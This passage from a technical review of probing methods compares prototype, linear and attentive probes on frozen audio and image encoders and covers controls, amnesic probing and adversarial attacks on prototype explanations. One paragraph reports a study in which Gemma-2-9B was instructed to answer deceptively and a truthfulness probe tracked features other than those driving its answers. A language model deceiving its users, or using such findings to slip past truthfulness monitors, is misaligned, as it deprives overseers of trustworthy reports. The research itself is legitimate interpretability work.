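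Experiments on photographs support this. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* tests a masked autoencoder on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A linear classifier on the average of the patch tokens is right 66.7% of the time. Weighting the tokens with a single learned query adds 768 parameters and raises accuracy to 71.7%. An attentive probe with slightly more than 200,000 parameters reaches 70.3%, while a linear probe on the summary token reaches 67.7% with almost four times as many parameters. The smaller probe is more accurate because it can give some patches more weight than others.

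Varying the number of prototypes per class helps show what prototypes add. With one real-valued prototype per class, the head is almost the same as a linear classifier that scores every patch and keeps the highest score, as explained earlier. The following table uses the ablation results for five encoders, where each prototype belongs to one class. AudioSet-20k is a subset of AudioSet with 527 classes, and ESC-50 has 50 classes of everyday sounds with one label per clip. The full number of prototypes per class is 10 on AudioSet-20k and 20 on the other two datasets. Scores are mAP, except on ESC-50, where they are accuracy.

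| Task | Linear | One prototype per class | Full number | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet-20k | 17.2 | 25.1 | 27.2 | 21.6 |
| URBAN-SED | 74.5 | 72.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| ESC-50 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 |

On AudioSet-20k, a single prototype per class accounts for eight of the ten points gained over the linear probe and already beats the attentive probe. This head has almost the same number of parameters as the linear probe, so capacity can't explain the gain. The gain probably comes from max pooling, which lets each class use its own best patch, while the attentive probe uses one set of weighted averages for all 527 classes.

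On the other two tasks, by contrast, one prototype per class does slightly worse than the linear probe. The gain appears only with several prototypes per class, perhaps because one class covers many different sounds. Even so, the full head on URBAN-SED scores higher than the attentive probe with about an eighth as many parameters.

*Unmute the Patch Tokens* attributes the advantage of prototypes to overlapping sounds. If a clip contains a siren, a dog and a car horn, an attentive probe has to compress all three into one vector, while different prototypes can respond to each. Prototypes should then lose their advantage when each clip has a single label, and they do on ESC-50 and Speech Commands, a set of short spoken words, where the attentive probe beats binarized prototypes in seven of twelve comparisons. With Dasheng on ESC-50, for example, the attentive probe scores 90.2% and the prototypes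 score 85.3%. In the medical image tests on DINOv3 described earlier, the attentive probe also won most comparisons with frozen prototype heads.

Overlapping sounds can't fully explain the lead of binarized prototypes over the attentive probe. On three of the general tasks, which consist of soundscapes with overlapping sounds, the lead is only 1.0 to 2.5 points, compared with more than five on AudioSet-20k and FSD50K. The soundscape tasks have between 10 and 28 classes and FSD50K has 200, so the number of classes may matter as much as the number of sounds in a clip.

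Neither study makes the direct comparison mentioned earlier, with a linear classifier that uses the same max pooling. The binarized results already make it unlikely that the gain depends on prototypes being typical examples, because the encoder doesn't produce vectors of plus and minus ones.

### The effect of pretraining

How much a probe gains from the patch tokens depends on how the encoder was trained. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in missing patches, which favors keeping local detail in the patch tokens but does little to collect it in a summary. Other methods directly train a summary of the whole image.

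In the image results of *Attention, Please!*, replacing a linear probe with an attentive one adds 7.9 points for a Base-size masked autoencoder and 13.6 for SimMIM, another masked method. It adds 24.3 points for DiT, an encoder trained to generate images from noise. The gain is only 0.5 points for DINO, which trains its summary token directly, and 0.4 for the Base size of DINOv3.

Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, found the same on photographs of plants and animals. Replacing a linear probe with an attentive one raised the accuracy of a large masked autoencoder from 51.8% to 76.3%, but raised that of a large DINOv2 only from 83.2% to 87.3%. The linear probe already had the better of two inputs, the summary token or the average of the patch tokens.

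Their results also include a reversal like ASiT's. I-JEPA is a method that hides parts of an image and predicts their representations instead of their pixels. On ImageNet, with small encoders, I-JEPA scored higher than the masked autoencoder with a linear probe, 52.4% to 49.8%. With an attentive probe, the masked autoencoder scored higher, 66.4% to 61.9%. Neither probe used prototypes, so reading the patch tokens can change rankings even without them.

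Further training with labels can make the summary token the better choice. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* also probed frozen versions of BEATs, EAT and SSLAM that had received extra training on AudioSet's labels. On AudioSet-20k, SSLAM's score rose from 17.0% to 45.7% with the linear probe and from 30.9% to 43.7% with binarized prototypes, which put the linear probe ahead. On the High Sierra Nevada birds, prototypes still scored higher, at 29.9% against 19.3%. The extra training seems to have gathered information about AudioSet's categories in the summary token, but much less about bird species.

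### Are prototype scores more faithful?

*Unmute the Patch Tokens* calls prototype probing a more faithful way to evaluate encoders, largely because its scores come closer to those after fine-tuning. On AudioSet-20k, binarized prototypes close 63% of the gap between the linear probe and fine-tuning for the EAT encoder, but only 13% for ASiT.

A smaller gap doesn't show that a probe ranks encoders correctly. If a new probe added ten points to every encoder, it would close much of the gap and leave the ranking as it was. A better test is to take every pair of encoders and check whether the probe puts them in the same order as fine-tuning. Published fine-tuning results are available for five of the encoders on AudioSet-20k, which makes ten pairs:

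| Encoder | Linear | Attentive | Binarized prototypes | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-MAE | 8.4 | 17.1 | 22.3 | 37.1 |
| ASiT | 18.4 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 38.6 |
| BEATs | 24.7 | 21.9 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| EAT | 17.3 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 40.2 |
| SSLAM | 17.0 | 24.4 | 30.9 | 40.9 |

The linear probe gets five of the ten pairs wrong, no better than guessing. Prototypes get three wrong and the attentive probe one. On ESC-50, prototypes get two wrong and the attentive probe three. These results favor prototypes and the attentive probe over the linear probe, but there are too few encoders to show that prototypes are more faithful than attention. On AudioSet-20k, the highest-scoring probe doesn't give the best ranking.

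Fine-tuned performance is also an unreliable measure of a representation's quality, since it depends on the head and the training settings. The five fine-tuned scores above differ by less than four points and come from separate papers. When Rauch and colleagues fine-tuned Audio-MAE on AudioSet-20k with a prototype layer instead of the usual pooling, its score rose from 37.3% to 38.6%, which put it above BEATs, at 38.3% in their comparison.

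The same problem affects the Bird-MAE results. The fine-tuned score of 55.3% comes from a model that also uses prototypes. When Rauch and colleagues fine-tuned the large Bird-MAE with attentive pooling instead, it scored 53.3%. The frozen prototype head scores 5.3 points below its fine-tuned version, and the frozen attentive probe scores about 5.5 points below its own, so the two probes come about equally close to fine-tuning.

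Fine-tuning can even lower the score. BirdAVES, an encoder that takes sound waves as input instead of spectrograms, scored 11.3% on the Powdermill bird task after fine-tuning, but 20.0% when frozen with a prototype head. Rauch and colleagues had chosen its training settings on the High Sierra Nevada task, where fine-tuning worked well, so the settings may not have suited Powdermill. Whatever the cause, the fine-tuned score doesn't measure what the frozen encoder contained.

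A more basic problem is that fine-tuning changes the tokens, so it measures how well an encoder can adapt, while a probe measures what is usable in the frozen tokens. The two can differ even when a probe reads every patch. In *Attention, Please!*, a Base-size masked autoencoder beats DINO after fine-tuning, 83.6% to 82.8%. With both encoders frozen, it trails DINO by 9.6 points with a linear probe and by 2.2 points with an attentive one. The attentive probe's ranking may still be correct for the frozen tokens, since the masked autoencoder may improve more when its weights can change.

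If an encoder will be used frozen, the best score among several probes matters more than the gap between probing and fine-tuning. Each score is a lower bound on what that kind of probe can read from the representation. Prototype probes often score highest on multi-label sound classification, but alone they would have understated the quality of Dasheng on ESC-50 and of the SimCLR encoder on most bird tasks. It is therefore safer to compare encoders using linear, attentive and prototype probes together.

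### Prototypes without exemplars

Both studies use prototypes as a way of pooling, and neither projects them onto training patches or tests whether people can understand them. Rauch and colleagues show one heat map, from an earlier prototype network for bird sounds, and leave the analysis of their own prototypes to future work. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* illustrates how its prototypes separate the sounds in one spectrogram, but it doesn't match the prototypes with training examples.

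Bird-MAE's real-valued prototypes could in principle be projected onto training patches, though it is unknown how much accuracy this would lose. A binarized prototype can't realistically equal a training patch, because its coordinates all have the same magnitude, while those of a real token vary. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length but doesn't remove this difference. If a token's coordinates roughly follow a normal distribution, even the binary vector that matches all of its signs has a cosine similarity of only about 0.80 with it. Projecting a binarized prototype would replace its plus and minus ones with the token's own values, which would undo the binarization.

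## What does a probe's accuracy show about what the encoder encodes?

Suppose a prototype head on a frozen encoder can tell whether the bird in a new photograph has a wing bar. It is tempting to go from this result to a claim about the encoder:

1. The head predicts property Y from the frozen representation.
2. Therefore, the representation encodes Y.
3. Therefore, the encoder uses Y.

A probe can predict a property Y accurately even if the encoder doesn't encode Y, because the probe's head may have learned Y from its own training labels or may rely on something that merely accompanies Y. Even if the encoder does encode Y, the network's later layers may ignore it.

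Testing the claim that the network uses Y also requires some behavior to measure. Prototype heads usually read the encoder's last layer, so no later part of the encoder could use Y. At that layer, the claim only makes sense if the network still has an output, such as predicted words or classes, that could change when Y is removed.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check the first inference. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to predict from that vector which of 45 part-of-speech tags the word has. They then built a control task by assigning each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "ran" might always be tagged as an adjective. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing each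 word and memorizing its tag.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, and it could have reached that score mostly by memorizing words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer.

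This design doesn't carry over directly to photographs, because it depends on the same words recurring in the test sentences, and every test photograph is new. If researchers shuffle the labels of individual photographs, every probe will score at chance on the test set, however much it has memorized. For the wing-bar question, a closer counterpart would be to label a random half of the species "yes" and test the head on new photographs of the same species. A head with many prototypes could assign one to each species. If it predicted these random labels as well as it predicted wing bars, its accuracy would show that the representation separates species, which is a weaker claim than that it represents wing bars.

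### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a trained probe predicts the labels and how hard the labels are to learn. They imagine a sender who has the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. A good probe makes the message short, but the receiver has to get the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

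The "online" code does this indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose the yes-or-no labels for 100 photographs are sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. With one encoder, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 after the first block and 0.95 after the second, so the message takes 10 + 9.7 + 4.4 ≈ 24 bits. With another encoder, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.7, and the message takes 67 bits. Probes trained on all 100 photographs might still be equally accurate for both encoders, in which case accuracy alone would not show the difference.

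The "variational" code charges for the probe directly:

L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

α is the distribution over the probe's weights that the sender and receiver agreed on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far β has moved from α, which gives the code length of the probe. The second term is the average code length of the labels when the weights are drawn from β.

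Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). However, the online code length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. In a separate part-of-speech test, they replaced all of ELMo's weights above that layer with random ones. Probe accuracy on the first layer that uses context fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

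A prototype head that outputs probabilities could use the online code without changing its design. But the description length would still depend on the head. In the bird-sound tests with one recording per species, the prototype head learned much faster than the attentive probe from the same frozen tokens, so a short description length partly reflects how well the head suits the task.

### The case for the strongest probe

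Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers shouldn't restrict probes at all. If the question is how much information the representation R contains about the label T, the natural measure is mutual information, and every probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after seeing it. H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss on new data, in bits per label. For two equally common classes, H(T) is 1 bit. If a probe's loss is 0.4 bits per label, the representation contains at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. A better probe with a loss of 0.1 bits raises this lower bound to 0.9 bits. The best available probe therefore gives the best estimate, even if that probe is large.

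Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks because the ideal solution to one is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favors those that memorize badly, although memorization is part of knowing a language. Selectivity can also conflict with other evidence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.5% on a control task and looked like the least selective one tested, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

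But the information argument undermines itself as a way to study encoders, as Pimentel and colleagues point out. An encoder almost never gives two different inputs exactly the same representation. In theory, then, the representation contains all the information about the label that the input did, and a perfect probe would measure a fact about language (or birds) instead of a fact about the encoder. They therefore subtract the information that a simpler representation already provides:

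gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The function c removes information, in this case a word's context. Of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech, BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences, resolved only 0.16 bits more than fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In six of eleven languages, the estimated gain was zero or negative. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates reflect the limits of the trained probes.

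Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should study how easily information can be extracted, which is the more useful question for prototype heads. A prototype head can test whether the encoder has placed the tokens of sparrows' wing bars close together, not whether a photograph of a sparrow contains a wing bar, which nobody doubts. The head's limits are an advantage for this test. The strongest probe matters when someone wants to claim that a property is missing.

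### Properties that go together

None of these measures guarantees that the probe detects the intended property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that instead detects how common a word is, because the two are correlated. A wing-bar probe could likewise detect the habitat behind the bird.

Researchers can remove a suspected shortcut from the input and test again. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, trained linear probes on frozen language models to predict a hospital patient's main diagnosis from medical records. The notes sometimes stated the diagnosis, so the researchers masked about 93,000 words such as "sepsis" and "heart failure" and trained new probes. Accuracy was 92.2% with masking and 91.8% without, by a measure that also accepts some closely related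 diagnoses. This shows that a probe can do without these words, but the original probe may still have relied on them, because the masked test used retrained probes. The result therefore doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the probe doesn't depend on explicit mentions.

### Removing a property from the representation

Testing the second inference requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's last layer and checked whether the model still predicted words correctly. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed each vector's components along the directions the classifier used. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common label.

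Any damage to the vectors could hurt word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the true value of the property back to the model to test whether this restored accuracy. Before any removal, word prediction accuracy was 94%, because the model's input included the word it had to predict.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
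|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe identified the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than chance, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal. BERT may still use phrase boundaries, since earlier layers could have used them before the removal. The procedure also removes only information that a linear classifier can find.

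The large drops in the table are less reliable than they look. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the vector's 768 directions, and removing random directions hurt word prediction nearly as much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of them, removing random directions hurt word prediction more than removing the property did.

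They then tried a gentler method, mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of all other classes. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% for grammatical relations and 65.4% for fine parts of speech, while removing equally many random directions left it at about 94%. BERT's output seems to depend on these properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, led to the same conclusion.

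Mean projection is easy to apply to a prototype head that uses class means. It makes the means of all classes coincide, so the head can no longer distinguish the classes. If the network's own output stays the same after the projection, the head was using a difference that the network doesn't use.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, this time within a single probe. The probe was a linear one for truthfulness, applied to the language model Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was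 most sensitive.

Removing 16 such shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed about 1%. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

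*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, was informative from the input layer through layer 15. Intervening along the probe's direction had by far its clearest effect at layer 5. Probe accuracy alone narrowed the search to the early layers but couldn't identify layer 5.

### Class prototypes from a network's own weights

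If a vision transformer was trained to classify images, it already has something like a prototype for each class. Its last step multiplies the summary token by a weight matrix with one row per class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treat these rows as class prototypes and compare them with the patch tokens at every layer:

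p = E · x

E is the matrix, x is a patch token, and p contains one score per class. The probe needs no training. The network normally applies E only to the final summary token, so the patch tokens might not have matched the right rows at all. In the last layer of a transformer with 32-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first among 1,000 for 61% of patch tokens. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches, this share fell to 0.1%, so the tokens acquire class information largely from each other.

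At least one patch token ranked the correct class first in 96% of images, but the network classified only 82% correctly. Some misclassified images therefore had a token that identified the correct class, but the network didn't use that information. The comparison favors the tokens, because it uses the correct label to choose among them.

Vilas and colleagues also tested whether linear probes identify the tokens that matter to the network. They trained a separate probe for every layer and token position, with ten images per class. Then they removed tokens in order of their scores and tracked the network's accuracy. If the scores reflect what the network uses, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are. In some inner layers the probes predicted the class more accurately than the matrix E did, but their scores didn't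 significantly predict which tokens the network needed. Scores based on E did predict this, about as well as an established explanation method.

This is good evidence that an accurate probe can miss what the network relies on, but weaker evidence that class prototypes are better than probes, because the two sets of scores differ in more than the source of the class weights. For the probes, Vilas and colleagues ranked tokens by how clearly each one showed the class. For E, they calculated how much the summary token would improve if it attended more to each token. That calculation takes the network's processing into account, which may explain much of E's advantage.

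The method also requires an output matrix for the classes being probed. DINOv3 and Bird-MAE were trained without class labels and have no such matrix, so a prototype head on either model has to learn its prototypes from new labels and lacks this link to the network's decisions.

### Why a prototype head can fail

A weak result has at least three possible causes. The encoder may have lost the property. The property may be present but contribute so little to the similarity measure that other differences outweigh it. Or the property may be clear in the tokens but lost in pooling, as when max pooling discards the number of sparrows in a photograph.

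A small example shows the second cause. Four photographs have these vectors:

| Photograph | Wing bar | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (3, 0.1) |
| 2 | Yes | (−1, 0.1) |
| 3 | No | (1, −0.1) |
| 4 | No | (−3, −0.1) |

The second coordinate shows the wing bar perfectly but accounts for only 0.2% of the total variance. A linear probe can put all its weight on that coordinate and classify all four photographs correctly. The class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Photograph 2 has a squared distance of 4 from its own class mean and 0.04 from the other, so a prototype head that picks the nearest mean misclassifies it. The same happens with photograph 3. Cosine similarity produces the same two errors, so accuracy is 50% with either measure, no better than guessing.

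In this example the classes also differ somewhat in the first coordinate, which makes the class means a poor guide for classifying photographs. More data would reduce a chance difference, but only slowly. With 1,000 photographs per class and no real difference in the first coordinate, the two means would still typically differ there by about 0.1. For a typical photograph, that is enough to make the first coordinate affect the classification roughly ten times as much as the second.

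If we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, the class means classify all four photographs correctly. This rescaling needs no labels, so it is an easy test to run. If it greatly improves a weak head, the information was in the representation but the similarity measure did not capture it. Prototypes trained freely on the labels could also classify the photographs correctly, for instance at (0, 1) and (0, −1), but these points lie far from any real photograph, and projection would undo the solution.

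Trained networks do represent some properties with much more variance than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two unrelated properties of their input, one easy to compute and one hard. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance just before the output and the hard one about 5%. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, they could still decode the easy property perfectly, but the hard one only at chance.

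The network still used the hard property. Shifting the vectors along that property's direction changed the network's answer about it but not the answer about the easy property, and a smaller shift was enough than for the easy property. Variance is therefore a poor guide to what a network uses, but distances and cosines depend heavily on variance.

Distances also leave out some of the information other classifiers use. In *METAPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2023) trained 1,010 classifiers for each combination of language task and frozen representation, then predicted the classifiers' decisions from the geometry of the vectors. Distances to clusters of training examples helped, but so did something a nearest-neighbor probe can't capture, a measure of how the boundary between two classes would move if a new example joined one of them.

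Researchers can tell the three causes apart by training other probes on the same tokens. If a linear probe succeeds on the same pooled vector, the similarity measure or the placement of the prototypes caused the failure. If only a probe on the separate patch tokens succeeds, pooling caused it. If even a large nonlinear probe on all the tokens fails, the information is probably missing or very hard to extract, although no finite set of probes can prove that it is absent.

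### Controls for a prototype head

Five controls would cover most of these problems, and the studies discussed so far include examples of four.

| Control | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | How much the head can memorize | None |
| Untrained encoder | What the input and architecture provide without learning | Vilas and colleagues |
| Linear probe on the same tokens | Whether prototypes add anything | Vasilakakis and Iakovidis |
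| Different numbers of prototypes | How much depends on the head's capacity | Rauch and colleagues; *Unmute the Patch Tokens* |
| Random prototypes | Whether the positions of the prototypes matter | *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* |

With shuffled labels, only the training score is informative. The version with randomly marked species makes the test score informative too.

A probe can be accurate even when the encoder is untrained. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe could read the easy property from a network with random weights at least 98% of the time. Color might be similarly easy to read from an untrained vision transformer, so a prototype that responds to a red crown need not reflect anything the encoder learned. Vilas and colleagues compared their class prototypes with a randomly initialized network, but they took the prototypes from output weights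 and didn't train a head.

Random prototypes are a demanding control. Suppose a head takes one vector of 768 numbers, computes its cosine with each prototype, and adds up the cosines using freely trained final weights. With 768 linearly independent random prototypes, this head can make the same predictions as any linear probe without offsets. Good accuracy would then come entirely from the final weights, and the exemplars nearest to the prototypes would explain nothing about the classes.

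Most of these controls take little compute when the encoder is frozen. Once researchers have stored the tokens, they can retrain the head alone. The control with an untrained encoder requires one more pass through the data.

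## Does the example shown to the user tell what the prototype detects?

Suppose a prototype passes these controls, and projection has made it identical to the token of a real training patch. The user sees the patch, which shows a bird's red, webbed foot. The prototype may respond to the red color, the webbing, or the wet sand under the foot. The user would see the same patch in all three cases, because the prototype is a point in the representation space and the patch is one input that the encoder maps to that point. Other inputs match the prototype if the encoder places them nearby.

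For example, two simple encoders might each describe a foot by its redness and webbing. The first spreads redness over a larger range, and the second does the same for webbing. The table shows squared distances to the prototype, which is the exemplar's own token.

| Foot | First encoder | Distance | Second encoder | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar: red, webbed | (3, 1) | 0 | (1, 3) | 0 |
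| Red, not webbed | (3, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 9 |
| Yellow, webbed | (0, 1) | 9 | (0, 3) | 1 |

The user sees the same photograph with both encoders, but the prototype mainly detects red feet with the first and webbed feet with the second.

### Altering one feature at a time

Nauta and colleagues tried to measure which features affect a prototype's similarity score. They trained a ProtoPNet on the CUB-200-2011 bird dataset, altered one feature of each photograph at a time, and recorded how much the photograph's similarity to a prototype fell.

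| Feature | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Hue | Shift all colors, for example from blue to purple |
| Saturation | Blend the photograph with its gray version |
| Contrast | Blend the photograph with a uniform gray |
| Shape | Warp the photograph along a wave |
| Texture | Smooth out fine detail with a noise filter |

If g is the similarity before the change and ĝ the similarity after it, at the same position, then g − ĝ is the feature's importance for that photograph. For the prototype as a whole, they average over all training photographs and weight each one by g:

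importance = Σ g(g − ĝ) / Σ g

The weights keep photographs without the relevant part from diluting the result. Suppose one photograph's similarity falls from 4 to 2.5, and another's stays at 0.5. The plain average drop is 0.75, but the weighted average is 1.33.

One of the 2,000 prototypes showed a red, webbed foot. Hue was important to it, but not shape, and the photographs of other species that matched it best had red feet rather than webbed ones. Another showed a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its best matches in other species had light and dark stripes around the eye. A user who relied on the example shown would have misread both prototypes.

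A prototype can also match different photographs for different reasons. For one prototype, shape was the most important feature overall, but some test photographs matched it because of hue, texture or contrast. A label such as "beak shape" that is right on average can therefore be wrong for the photograph the user is looking at.

The scores are hard to check, since nobody knows in advance what a prototype responds to. Nauta and colleagues report that scores from the training and test photographs don't differ significantly, but the p-values they give are tiny, which would normally mean the scores do differ. The alterations also overlap, because smoothing away texture can blur shapes too. Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each alteration so that all five moved the encoder's vectors by the same average distance. A feature that barely affects the vectors therefore got a stronger alteration,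 so the scores are better for comparing prototypes than for ranking features.

Despite these problems, altering the input has an advantage over inspecting pictures because it tests the model's own computation. Its main limit is that it covers only the features someone thought to alter.

### More exemplars, or separate features

A simpler remedy is to show several exemplars. *This Looks Like Those* does this by turning each prototype into a ball that contains several training patches, and it reached similar accuracy when applied to three existing prototype networks. One training loss pulls several prototypes toward each image so that the balls fill with patches, and another keeps the balls small. Prototypes whose balls stay empty are dropped.

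Elhadri and colleagues object that users still have to work out what the patches have in common. Ten crowns from the same sparrow species share their color, stripes and shape, so they do little to show which of these the prototype detects. Patches help more when one feature appears without another, as in the photographs of other species that had red feet without webbing.

*LucidPPN* (2024) instead separates color from the other features inside the model. One branch receives a grayscale version of the photograph, so it can use only shape and texture, which remain mixed. A second branch handles color. The model multiplies the two branches' responses at each position and keeps the maximum, so a user can see how much each branch contributed to a match.

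In figures collected by Janusz and colleagues for the encoder ConvNeXt-Tiny, LucidPPN was less accurate than PIP-Net on birds (81.5% versus 84.3%) but more accurate on cars (91.6% versus 88.2%). An ordinary classifier with the same encoder scored 88.4% on birds and 92.4% on cars. Color may be harder to separate usefully on birds, whose markings often combine a particular color with a particular shape.

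### Noise that moves a match

People can at least see color and shape, but Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, studied image changes that people barely notice. They argued that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. Their two experiments show that the network can rate patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look alike. These are early results, on convolutional encoders trained end to end with their prototypes.

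In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified bird photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would lower the prototype's similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as the belly. The search took 40 small steps and could change each color value by at most 8 out of 255, too little for people to notice. Afterward, the head prototype matched the belly, often with a very high score. In the examples they present, the network still named the right species, so only the explanation changed.

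Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five matched the new place better than the old one. They also tested adversarial training, a standard defense that trains the network on images with such noise added.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy | Photographs with a moved match |
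|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The defense prevents most of the moved matches but lowers accuracy by about 20 points, and around 30% of the photographs remain vulnerable. A photograph counts as vulnerable if any one of five prototypes can be moved, so a given prototype may be harder to move than the rates suggest.

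This experiment shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance. It gives little evidence of how often the two diverge in ordinary photographs, because someone with full access to the network designed the noise for this purpose.

### Compression marks as a hidden feature

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller but leaves faint marks in the picture. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed all the training photographs of those species to a quality setting of 20%. Such a difference between species could arise by accident, without an attacker, if their photographs came from different websites. The researchers trained three ProtoPNets on this partly compressed set and tested them on photographs with the same pattern of compression, then on the original photographs.

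For the compressed species, they also tracked the best-matching prototype of correctly classified test photographs. In the cases they show, its similarity dropped sharply when they used the uncompressed version of the same photograph, and different prototypes ranked highest. They don't report an average drop, so the accuracy figures are better evidence of how common the problem was. The last two columns of the table show results for new models trained to remedy the problem by giving each training image a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species.

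| Encoder | Same compression | Original photographs | Remedy, same compression | Remedy, original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, so the entire loss comes from those species, and their accuracy must have fallen by 63 to 72 points. The networks had learned to use compression as a sign of the species, but the exemplars looked like ordinary pictures of birds' heads and wings.

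Random compression during training lowers accuracy much less than adversarial training does. ProtoPNets trained on the unaltered dataset scored 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% with these encoders, so random compression reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it made the similarities steadier but didn't fully solve the problem. It also requires knowing in advance that compression is the feature to worry about.

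Several exemplars per prototype wouldn't have exposed this shortcut, because all the training patches of a compressed species carry the same marks. Human correction has a similar limit, because a user could flag the colored patches in the earlier skin-lesion example but not compression marks they can't see. Elhadri and colleagues describe two systems that use human correction. In ProtoPDebug, users flag prototypes that rely on something irrelevant, and an extra training loss keeps the model from learning them again. R3 trains a model of people's preferences and uses it to reselect and retrain prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues add that ambiguous prototypes are hard for people to judge, that corrections can lower accuracy when useful features look strange to people, and that malicious feedback can damage the model.

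### Classifying birds with pictures of cars

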